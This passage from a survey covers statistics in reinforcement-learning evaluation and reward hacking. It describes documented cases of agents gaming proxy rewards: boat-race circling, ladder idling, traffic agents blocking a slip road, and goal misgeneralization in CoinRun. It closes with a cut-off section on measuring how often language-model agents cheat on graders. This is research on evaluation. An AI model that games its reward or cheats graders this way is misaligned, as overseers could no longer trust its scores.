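| DeepMind Control Suite, six tasks | Eight of nine algorithms improve on at least one of the others | Most do not consistently rank above the algorithms they were said to beat |
| Procgen, 16 video games | UCB-DrAC beats PLR | The probability of improvement is 40–50% |

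The first row is the strongest case, because 100 runs per game show that the published order was wrong. Overlapping intervals are weaker evidence, because the right interval to examine is the one for the difference between two algorithms, which can exclude 0 even when their separate intervals overlap. Suppose two algorithms average 10 and 13, each with a standard error of 1. Their 95% intervals are roughly 8 to 12 and 11 to 15, which overlap. But the difference of 3 has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$, so its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 and excludes 0.

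Agarwal and colleagues make the same point and give an example of the opposite mistake. With five to 15 runs, SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant, but more runs showed that it was real. They therefore advise reporting the range of differences that fits the data rather than labelling a comparison "significant" or "not significant". Several rows of the table show only that the evidence for a published claim was too weak, not that the claim was false.

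On Procgen, many published improvements had a probability of improvement between 50% and 70%. The researchers take this as a sign that some of them may be spurious. As noted above, the gains could also be real but small compared with the variation between runs.

### How many seeds a gain needs

The number of seeds needed to detect a gain follows from a short calculation. Suppose researchers train two algorithms with $n$ seeds each, and the runs of both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Each average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The variances of independent averages add, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

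$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}} .$$

The researchers will call the difference significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds $z_\alpha = 1.96$ standard errors. If the true difference $\delta$ sits exactly at this threshold, they will miss it half of the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below $\delta$ as above it. To detect it in 80% of studies, $\delta$ must lie a further $z_\beta = 0.84$ standard errors above the threshold:

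$$\delta = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} .$$

The first part comes to about 15.7, so each algorithm needs about $15.7\,(\sigma/\delta)^2$ seeds, and halving the gain $\delta$ quadruples that number. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the formula to language models, using a standard deviation of 5 percentage points from his own runs. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds per version, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99.

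A study with too few seeds can miss real gains, and it tends to exaggerate those it detects. Suppose the true gain is 2 points, the standard deviation across seeds is 5, and the researchers use five seeds per version. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so an observed gain must be at least 6.2 points to count as significant. About 9% of such studies will find a gain that large, and all of them will overstate the true gain at least threefold. If journals and conferences prefer significant results, published gains will be too large even when every researcher is honest, and they will shrink when others repeat the work.

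*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) gives an early example of the calculation, comparing two versions of the algorithm DDPG that explore in different ways. With five seeds per version, the difference was not significant. With ten, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 732 to 2,612. Given the observed difference and standard deviations of 1,086 and 1,454, the formula gives 9.7 seeds per version, so the first experiment used about half the necessary number.

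The formula needs an accurate value of $\sigma$. Verma warns that $\sigma$ must be the standard deviation between runs with different seeds, not the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a small set of test questions. Researchers often have to estimate it from three or four runs. If the estimate is half the true value, the calculated number of seeds will be a quarter of what they need.

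Reducing $\sigma$ can take less compute than adding seeds. In Verma's experiments, a model with its weights compressed to four bits had about a third of the standard deviation of the uncompressed version, so it needed about seven seeds instead of 56. The number of seeds needed also depends on the score. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory on small grid worlds. Detecting a 10-point difference took only three seeds when the score was an average over the whole learning curve, because averaging removes much of the noise. It took 93 seeds when the score was the share of runs that learned the task at all. Three pilot runs could have supported a claim about final success only if the gap were about 20 points or more.

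Some questions can't be answered by adding seeds. In the same study, 21 seeds were enough to estimate the difference in final success to within 5 points on a fixed set of 64 test maps, but estimating it that precisely for new maps required 178. No number of seeds would have been enough to estimate the success of the agent without memory that precisely on new maps, because 64 maps were too small a sample.

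### Re-testing gains in language-model reasoning

The same problems reappeared when researchers began using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning in language models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models under standard conditions. Two of their tests, AIME'24 and AIME'25, each contain 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to a model's score.

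They first measured how much the score of an unchanged model depends on the way it is tested:

- Between 20 random seeds, accuracy varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24. The seed here affects the model's random choice of words, not its training.
- Changing the temperature, which controls how random that choice is, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes improbable words, moved them by up to 8.
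- The same model scored up to 8 points differently on five computing clusters.
- Switching between two testing programs changed one model's score from 22.2 to 17.7 and left another's at 26.6.
- Cutting off long answers or leaving out the prompt format that a model had learned lowered its score.

Some of the hardware effect is probably chance. Single tests of the most affected model had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so if five identical machines each ran ten tests, their averages would typically span 4 points.

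Hochlehnert and colleagues then chose the best settings for each model and repeated the AIME tests ten times. The following results are for R1-Distill and models made by training it further with reinforcement learning. R1-Distill is a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger one.

| Model | AIME'24 | Gain | AIME'25 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
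| R1-Distill | 28.7 | – | 22.3 | – |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 2.6 | 22.7 | 0.4 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 3.3 | 24.0 | 1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 7.6 | 27.0 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 8.3 | 30.3 | 8.0 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but none of the three models showed a significant improvement. DeepScaleR did improve on both AIME'24 and the newer AIME'25. Most of the other gains were smaller on AIME'25, which suggests that developers had tuned their methods to the older problems. The clearest case is LIMR, built on a different model with 7 billion parameters. It gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 and lost 0.9 on AIME'25.

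Hochlehnert and colleagues are probably too harsh on some of these models. They support their conclusion with a chart in which the new models' average scores fall within the range of R1-Distill's scores on single tests. This compares averages of ten tests with the spread of individual tests, which confuses standard error with standard deviation, as described earlier. By the standard deviations in their results, FastCuRL's gain is 3.7 standard errors on AIME'24 and 2.3 on AIME'25. With so many models being compared, the second figure is not overwhelming evidence of a gain, though it hardly suggests there was none.

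In another respect, the analysis is too generous, because all ten tests used the same trained model and so count as a single run of the training method. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a gap of 7.7 points between training seeds of one model, about as large as the best gain in the table.

Reinforcement learning had clearer effects on models that had not already been trained on examples of reasoning. Three methods raised a 7-billion-parameter base model from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, but the model's developers had reached 82.9% with ordinary instruction training. The Open Reasoner Zero method did better than the instruction-trained version of its base model on five of the six tests.

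Supervised training on worked solutions gave larger gains than reinforcement learning, and these gains also carried over to AIME'25. OpenThinker, for instance, gained about 18 points on both AIME sets. The comparison is uneven, however, because the worked solutions came from larger and stronger models. All the models tested were also small and from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show what reinforcement learning achieves at the scale of the leading laboratories.

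Reported gains can also be inflated when the original model's score is too low. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts that in 2025 Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. These papers gave much lower scores for the original models than others had already published, and the improvements disappeared when compared with the higher scores. Repeating the new model's test would not reveal this error, because the error is in the original model's score.

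### Inconsistent curves and missing data

Readers could correct many of these problems themselves if papers published the score of every run. In *Open RL Benchmark*, Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024) looked at how influential papers present learning curves and found no common practice on any point. Some older papers do not say what the vertical axis measures. The meaning of the shaded band varies, as described earlier. One paper shows only half a standard deviation, and five omit the band or do not explain it. Several smooth their curves, but only one describes the method precisely. The papers were hand-picked, so they show that some leading researchers use these practices but not how common the practices are overall.

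The numbers behind the curves are usually unavailable. Many software libraries publish only summary tables or images of their results. Cleanba, a paper on a system for training on many processors, had to rerun an older algorithm, IMPALA, for comparison because it found only smoothed curves for a set of games that did not match the standard 57.

Huang and colleagues built a public collection of about 25,000 runs, totalling more than eight years of computing. Each run comes with its settings, software versions and the exact command that produced it. In one example, they tested a change to PPO by running the modified version three times per task and comparing it with standard PPO runs from the collection. The change made results worse on Atari games but not on simulated robots. Reusing runs saves computing time and makes it harder to report a weak baseline, since anyone can look up the same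 scores.

Conferences have tried to improve reporting through their submission rules. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has asked authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist since 2019, as Joelle Pineau and colleagues describe in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. By 2021 the checklist included a question about error bars. Agarwal and colleagues hope such requirements will give researchers a practical reason to use rigorous statistics, which otherwise lead to more modest claims and bring little reward.

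The evidence that the checklist changed practice is indirect. Huang and colleagues mention it alongside a recent push to share source code, but add that researchers often stop maintaining the code once the paper is out. They do not compare papers from before and after 2019, so their work does not show how much the checklist contributed. A question about error bars is also easy to satisfy, since researchers could truthfully answer yes with three runs and a band of half a standard deviation.

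### The cost of naming a winner

A more radical response, which grew out of an attempt to make benchmarks fairer, is to stop relying on them as the main evidence for a new algorithm. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) criticise the usual procedure, in which researchers tune an algorithm's settings for a task and then report new runs with the best settings. This leaves the luck involved in tuning out of the reported interval and the effort of tuning out of the score. As an extreme case, they imagine an algorithm that treats every policy weight as a setting. All the learning would happen during tuning, so the algorithm would appear to solve the task at once.

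They propose testing only "complete" algorithms, which choose their own settings, if necessary at random from a stated range. They also show that dividing scores by a reference algorithm's scores and averaging the ratios can produce any ranking. Suppose A scores 10 and 40 on two tasks, and B scores 20 on both. If A is the reference, B averages (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 and beats A, which averages 1. Using B as the reference reverses the result.

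To avoid this, Jordan and colleagues convert each score to a percentile among the runs of all the algorithms. They then set the task weights with a game between two imaginary players, in which one picks an algorithm and the other picks the task and reference that make it look worst. This prevents an algorithm from winning just because the benchmark contains many tasks that suit it. But the procedure needs between 1,000 and 10,000 runs per task, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

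In their 2024 paper, Jordan and colleagues ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then drew smaller samples from these results, as Agarwal and colleagues had done. With 100 seeds and equal weights for all tasks, the average confidence interval was still 0.15 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds unless one algorithm performed far better than the rest.

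Jordan and colleagues also advise against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per task, while Agarwal and colleagues consider ten enough. Agarwal and colleagues checked the interval for one algorithm at a time and used summaries that resist extreme scores. Jordan and colleagues used the mean and required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, which is the right standard for a complete ranking. Ten runs may therefore be enough for an approximate interval around one interquartile mean, but not for declaring a winner among eight similar algorithms.

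Large differences take far fewer runs to establish. If two algorithms differ by twice the standard deviation of their runs, the seed formula gives only four seeds each, or a few more after a correction for small samples. Rainbow's clear lead over DQN on Tanaka and Mahmood's five games was of this kind. The number of runs becomes prohibitive when researchers want to rank algorithms that perform almost equally well, and that ranking matters less to anyone choosing between them.

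### Benchmarks and tests of how an algorithm works

Jordan and colleagues consider cost a secondary problem. Their main complaint is that a benchmark shows which algorithm did well but not why. They recommend what they call scientific testing, controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, and they surveyed papers from the NeurIPS conference of 2022 to see how common it is. Leaving out theoretical work, they found 144 papers on reinforcement learning:

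| Type of experiment | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of algorithms on benchmarks | 131 | 91% |
| Removal or variation of parts and settings | 73 | 51% |
| Tests of how an algorithm works | 51 | 35% |
| Qualitative examples or illustrations | 49 | 34% |

About two-thirds of the papers, then, contained no qualitative example of any kind, which would include a description of what an agent actually did.

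The researchers demonstrate their approach on a small grid of four rooms with two goals. The nearer goal is 10 steps from the start and worth 5 points, and the farther one is 17 steps away and worth 10 points. They compare two ways of encouraging an agent to explore. One adds a bonus reward for actions that the agent has rarely tried, and the other starts some episodes in places that it has rarely visited. They run each version 100 times and record where the agents go as well as what they earn.

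Agents with too small a bonus settled for the nearer goal and rarely explored beyond it, while those with a very large bonus practically ignored the real reward until the bonus had faded. Agents that started in unfamiliar places spent more time in the far room at every bonus size the researchers tried, and learned to act well over a larger part of the grid. A benchmark with one fixed bonus would have shown only which method earned more, and that result might have depended on the bonus chosen.

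The case for benchmarks is that findings from a tiny grid may not carry over to a neural network that plays from images. Jordan and colleagues accept this, and would keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside a controlled experiment. They also acknowledge that testing how an algorithm works can take as many runs as a benchmark. Someone choosing an algorithm for a real task needs to know how well it performs there, whatever the explanation. Hochlehnert and colleagues discovered which gains in reasoning were real by carefully rerunning a benchmark.

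A benchmark with enough seeds can show that one algorithm earns more than another on a particular set of tasks. Most new papers also credit the improvement to the idea they introduce, which can be badly wrong. The comparison of PPO with TRPO showed that most of PPO's advantage came from details its inventors had barely mentioned. Jordan and colleagues are right that a higher score is not enough to support a claim about causes, and only about a third of the papers they surveyed offered more direct evidence.

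## High scores earned by unintended behaviour

An agent can earn a high average return by doing something nobody wanted. More seeds and better statistics make the average more accurate, but they don't reveal how the agent earned it. Much of the evidence comes from games and simulators, where researchers can watch the agent, record a second measure alongside its reward, or change the task and see what it does.

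### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

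The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Even so, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

If random play scores close to 0, this agent's human-normalised score is about 1.2, so a results table would list it as a superhuman racer.

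Similar behaviour is much older than deep learning. Marklund and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to steer a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving.

### A learned reward and the top of a ladder

OpenAI suggested several remedies, including having the agent learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race, and having people judge its behaviour during training. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined these two ideas on nine Atari games. The agent never saw the game score. It first imitated an expert player, then trained on the output of a reward model, a second neural network that estimates the reward from the screen.

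The reward model learned from pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. An annotator marked the better clip in each pair, and the model learned to assign it the higher total reward. In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that chose whichever clip earned more game points. This let the researchers run many experiments and check the learned reward against the real score.

They then froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning from new comparisons. The predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

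In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key needed to complete the level. Marklund and colleagues report that the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it received learned reward for being there. In Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, but usually did not jump up to catch the suspect.

The ladder case resembles the earlier example of the robot that stays at the loading dock, because in both the agent receives reward for a step towards the goal as if it had reached the goal. Human choices probably did not cause the error in the ladder case, since the comparisons used to train the frozen models seem to have come from the scoring program. Ibarz and colleagues point to timing instead. A comparison shows which clip earned more points but not when it earned them, so the model can easily assign reward to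 the moments just before a real reward. An agent that stops just short of the real reward can therefore keep collecting the learned one.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. If the annotator keeps comparing pairs of clips, some clips start to show the idle agent. The annotator rejects them, and the model lowers the reward it predicts for idling.

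Human annotators introduced other errors. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the player died, although the game does not deduct points for this, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes earned more learned reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. The researchers could recognise all these failures because each game also had an official score, whereas most real tasks have no second measure unless someone builds one.

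### A public list of cases

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use that term for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples by then, with varied causes:

- A robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down.
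- A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a fault in the simulator.
- A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, which made the human evaluator think that it had succeeded.

These cases prove that a high score does not guarantee the intended behaviour, since one well-documented counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The problem also occurs with more than one algorithm and more than one way of writing rewards.

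The list cannot show how often this happens. Krakovna introduced it in 2018 in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, merging several earlier lists and inviting readers to submit more. The post restricts the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", and it includes programs produced by simulated evolution as well as reinforcement learning agents. According to a comment under the post, recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions, so the length of the list depends partly on publicity.

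The sixty cases don't show how common unintended behaviour is, because nobody counted the agents that behaved as intended. Sixty cases would be 10% of 600 trained agents but 0.01% of 600,000. People are also more likely to report amusing failures than dull ones, and they can't report failures they never noticed. The next section covers some language-model agents for which rates have been measured.

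Krakovna and colleagues also point out that finding a loophole is a sign of success for a researcher developing learning algorithms, who wants to know whether the algorithms can find policies with a high return. It is a failure when someone wants the agent to race boats or stack blocks. Both views are reasonable, but they concern different claims. The lagoon agent's score is good evidence that its algorithm can maximise a reward, but no evidence that the agent can win a race.

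### Recording the true reward alongside the proxy

Case reports usually describe one agent after something has gone wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied reward hacking under controlled conditions. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards and scored each agent by a separate true reward not used in its training.

The experiments used four environments. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls some of the cars on a highway while a model of human driving controls the rest. In the COVID-19 simulator, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, loosen or keep social-distancing rules in a population based on Austin, Texas. In the glucose simulator, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

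Each proxy had one of three faults. It gave the right quantities the wrong weights, used a different quantity to stand for the same idea, or measured the right quantity in only part of the environment. The researchers then varied the size of the agents' networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the environment, and recorded whether the true reward fell as the networks grew:

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change in behaviour |
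|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
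| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Rewards low health risk instead of low cost | Yes | No |

The third traffic proxy rewards high average speed, although the designers want short journeys. Cars on a slip road have to merge onto a busy highway. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks avoided that slowdown by stopping their cars on the slip road and never merging.

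A hypothetical example shows how this behaviour can raise the score. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join, and all have 1,000 metres to travel. If the tenth car merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second, even counting the stationary car. But if the simulation ends after 300 seconds and the tenth car's journey time is recorded as 300 seconds, the average journey time rises from 50 to 66 seconds.

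In the COVID-19 simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy reward was high. The true reward also included a political penalty, which was large because the rules were strict while few people were visibly ill. Some public-health officials might well prefer the larger network's policy, so calling it misaligned depends on accepting the researchers' choice of true reward.

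The glucose result depends on a similar choice. Agents with larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar further, but used more insulin. The researchers defined the true reward as the cost to a patient with little money, and priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so the researchers counted it as a failure even though it was safer.

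The shooting penalty in Riverraid had a better outcome. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

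### Better optimisation with worse results

Pan and colleagues also tested other ways of making agents more capable. When they trained agents for longer on a version of Riverraid that penalised jerky movement too lightly, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. When they let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell, so agents with almost equal returns differed in how well they did the real job. More testing for infection in the COVID-19 simulator had a similar but smaller effect.

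These results are a problem for anyone who uses a benchmark to measure progress. A weak agent may behave acceptably only because it cannot find the loophole, so a better algorithm can raise the reported score and make the agent behave worse. In four of the nine cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, and extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted the fall in true reward.

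A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards offers little protection against reward hacking. The researchers ran each of several policies for 30 episodes and found that the two rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including some where reward hacking occurred. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for agents near the start of training, though often still high. It was negative only in the merging task with the speed proxy. As with the parcel scans, a proxy can closely match the true reward in one policy's episodes but not in another's.

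The researchers also tried to detect the bad policies without using the true reward. They chose a trusted policy with acceptable behaviour, then measured how differently an unknown policy would act in the same situations. They scored each detector by the probability that a randomly chosen bad policy looked more unusual than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector, based on the average difference between the policies' action probabilities, scored 89% on a traffic bottleneck but only 45% on COVID-19. Another, based on the range of those differences, scored 88% on COVID-19 but only 57% on one of the merging tasks, so a user would not know in advance which detector to trust.

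The researchers deliberately built faulty proxies and chose which faults to test, so the five cases of reward hacking among the nine proxies in the table don't show how often proxy rewards cause it in general. True reward fell with one of the four proxies that had the wrong weights and three of the four that used a different quantity, but nine cases are too few to establish a pattern. Still, the proxies are plausible. A city might well measure average speed, for example, because it is easier than tracking every journey. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than a list of anecdotes that ordinary mistakes can cause reward hacking and that more capable agents can make it worse.

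### Correcting a faulty reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reuses the traffic, COVID-19 and glucose simulators and adds a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. In the grid world, stepping on a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, and an agent rewarded for how the tomatoes look never waters them all. In the traffic simulator, agents again blocked the slip road. In the COVID-19 simulator, they kept strict rules in place when infections were low.

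In the glucose experiment, the true objective is the patient's health and the proxy emphasises low cost, so the unwanted policy saves money at the expense of health. The other paper reverses these roles and treats cost as the true objective. Recording both measures shows that they conflict, but someone still has to decide which matters more. A reader can disagree with that decision only if the paper reports both.

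The researchers keep the original proxy and learn a correction to add to it:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Compare its episodes with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers.
3. Ask which episode in each pair is better.
4. Adjust the correction to fit the answers, then train again.

The method discourages changes to the proxy reward where it already ranked a pair of episodes correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, the method favours lowering the worse episode's reward over raising the better one's, because a loophole usually gives too much reward for bad behaviour.

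After two corrections, the method clearly outperformed all the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, in every environment except the traffic simulator, where it matched the best alternative. The corrected agents also did better than the reference policy in all four environments.

The results come from three seeds, and a program made the comparisons by consulting the true reward, with some random error. The results show that a few well-chosen comparisons can repair a reward if the judge knows what matters. A human judge who overlooked the political damage from a lockdown would not correct for it. A repaired reward is also still a proxy, and in the glucose simulator performance eventually got worse when training ran longer than it had during the repair.

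### Pong agents that follow the opponent

Anyone who watched the boat-race agent could see that it was misbehaving. Other agents look right in the original task because the intended rule and an unintended one lead to the same actions there. Researchers can tell which rule such an agent has learned only by changing the task.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, begin with Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents use the opponent's paddle to position their own. Maps of the parts of the screen that most influence the agent's network had not revealed this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as would be expected if the agent were playing properly.

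To test the agents, the researchers changed the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle stayed still whenever the ball moved towards the agent. The ball behaved as before, and the agent's task was no harder. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, roughly from winning 21–2 to losing 6–21. PPO fell from 18 to −15, and three variants of DQN fell to between −13 and −18. IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience on many processors at once, fell only from 9 to 6.

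The researchers built a library of such changes, called HackAtari, and tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 30, but its full list contains 32.) They took most of the agents from public collections and tested them for 30 episodes per version, without any further training. The table gives the interquartile mean of the scores before and after a selection of the changes:

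| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: cars stop | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
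| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

To compare games, the researchers calculate the change in performance relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|} ,$$

where $M$ and $R$ are the agent's and the random player's scores in the original game, and $M'$ and $R'$ are their scores in the altered one. If random play scores about −21 in both versions of Pong, DQN's change is (6 − 40) / 40 = −85% and IMPALA's is (27 − 30) / 30 = −10%. On the 15 games that the researchers also tested with people, IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10, and they report that the other algorithms did worse still.

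IMPALA's advantage may come from its larger network rather than its learning algorithm. The paper is inconsistent about which network PPO used, since one passage describes the same simple network as DQN's and another describes a network like IMPALA's. The researchers also had to test IMPALA with different software from the other algorithms.

Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw images coped much better with colour changes. The best of these, which used decision trees, lost about 20% overall, but most changes to how a game works still caused large drops for this type of agent.

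### Weak transfer or the wrong goal

One objection is that these agents do not transfer well to new conditions. They learned one game and the researchers tested them on another, so a low score does not necessarily mean that they learned the wrong thing in the original game. Similarly, a chess player who has learned the game properly can still lose at a variant with different rules.

Blüml and colleagues accept that earlier tests on harder versions were open to this objection, so they chose changes that should make the games easier or leave them equally hard. To check this, they had people recruited online play 15 of the games. The paper reports 128 participants in its description of the study and 134 in its results. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the altered version for 15. Players' average scores were much higher on the altered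 version in 11 games and noticeably higher in two. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the altered version has police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changes.

This is good evidence that most of the changes do not make the games harder for people. The size of the human improvement is less certain, because everyone played the altered version last, after about half an hour of practice. A comparison group that kept playing the original would have shown how much of the gain came from practice. The researchers also chose these 15 games partly because most agents did badly on the altered versions, so the results do not show how agents would do on a random selection of changes.

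People have seen objects in many colours and know that a red boxer is still a boxer. An agent that has seen its own character in only one colour during 200 million frames of training has had no opportunity to learn this. Its collapse in Boxing shows that it no longer recognises what is on the screen. This is a serious weakness, but it is not evidence that the agent has the wrong goal.

The results for Freeway also favour the objection. In this game a chicken has to cross a busy road, and the researchers stopped the cars in two different ways. PPO scored 31 in the original game, 8 in the first modified version and 39 in the second, but IMPALA scored 35 in the first and 11 in the second. A consistent wrong goal would be unlikely to produce such erratic results, whereas networks that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar images easily could.

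Pong is more convincing because the objects look the same as before and the researchers made a specific prediction based on how the opponent moves. Even there, the agents were still trying to return the ball, which was the right goal, but they had learned to find it from the wrong cue. That matters to anyone who wants to use the agent against a different opponent, but it is a different problem from driving a boat in circles.

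Kangaroo is closer to the CoastRunners boat race, because its agents also learned to do what the official score rewarded. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. When the enemies are removed, she can walk to the joey safely, yet the three agents in the table scored almost nothing. The researchers note that agents in this game prioritise fighting enemies over rescuing the joey.

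### CoinRun

It would be clearer that an agent had learned the wrong goal if it kept all its skills in the altered task but used them to do something else. Langosco and colleagues describe such an agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left of each level and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward.

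During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there competently. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training favoured the first rule over the second. Weak transfer is a poor explanation for the agent's behaviour, because the agent could still play the game. The reward was not at fault either, because the agent earned it only by collecting the coin, which is what the designers wanted it to do.

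In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment. When they put the coin in the middle of the level, the agent typically ignored it and ran to the end, so its score was low. They then trained agents with the coin at random positions in the last 20% of the level, which was enough for the agents to find the coin anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that the problem became less common as they placed the coin randomly on more of the training levels.

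Adding more levels of the same kind would not have helped. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent trained on 100,000 levels and still learned the wrong goal, because the coin was at the right-hand end of all of them. Another agent learned to pursue the coin by training further on the altered levels, where it received no reward.

Longer testing would not have revealed the problem either. On the training levels, an agent that has learned to reach the coin and one that has learned to reach the end of the level can follow the same path. Their returns are then identical, like those of parcel robots A and C, but here a separate count of coins would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to notice that the coin is always at the end of the level and build a test that places it elsewhere.

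## Scores and cheating rates of language-model agents

In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to show that the agent had learned the wrong goal. Language-model agents, which can run commands, edit files or search the web on their own, are harder to test this way. Their tasks, such as writing software or doing office work, are longer, and nobody can list every route to a good score. Testers have begun to publish the share of attempts in which an agent cheated alongside its score.

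### Automatic graders and the pass rate

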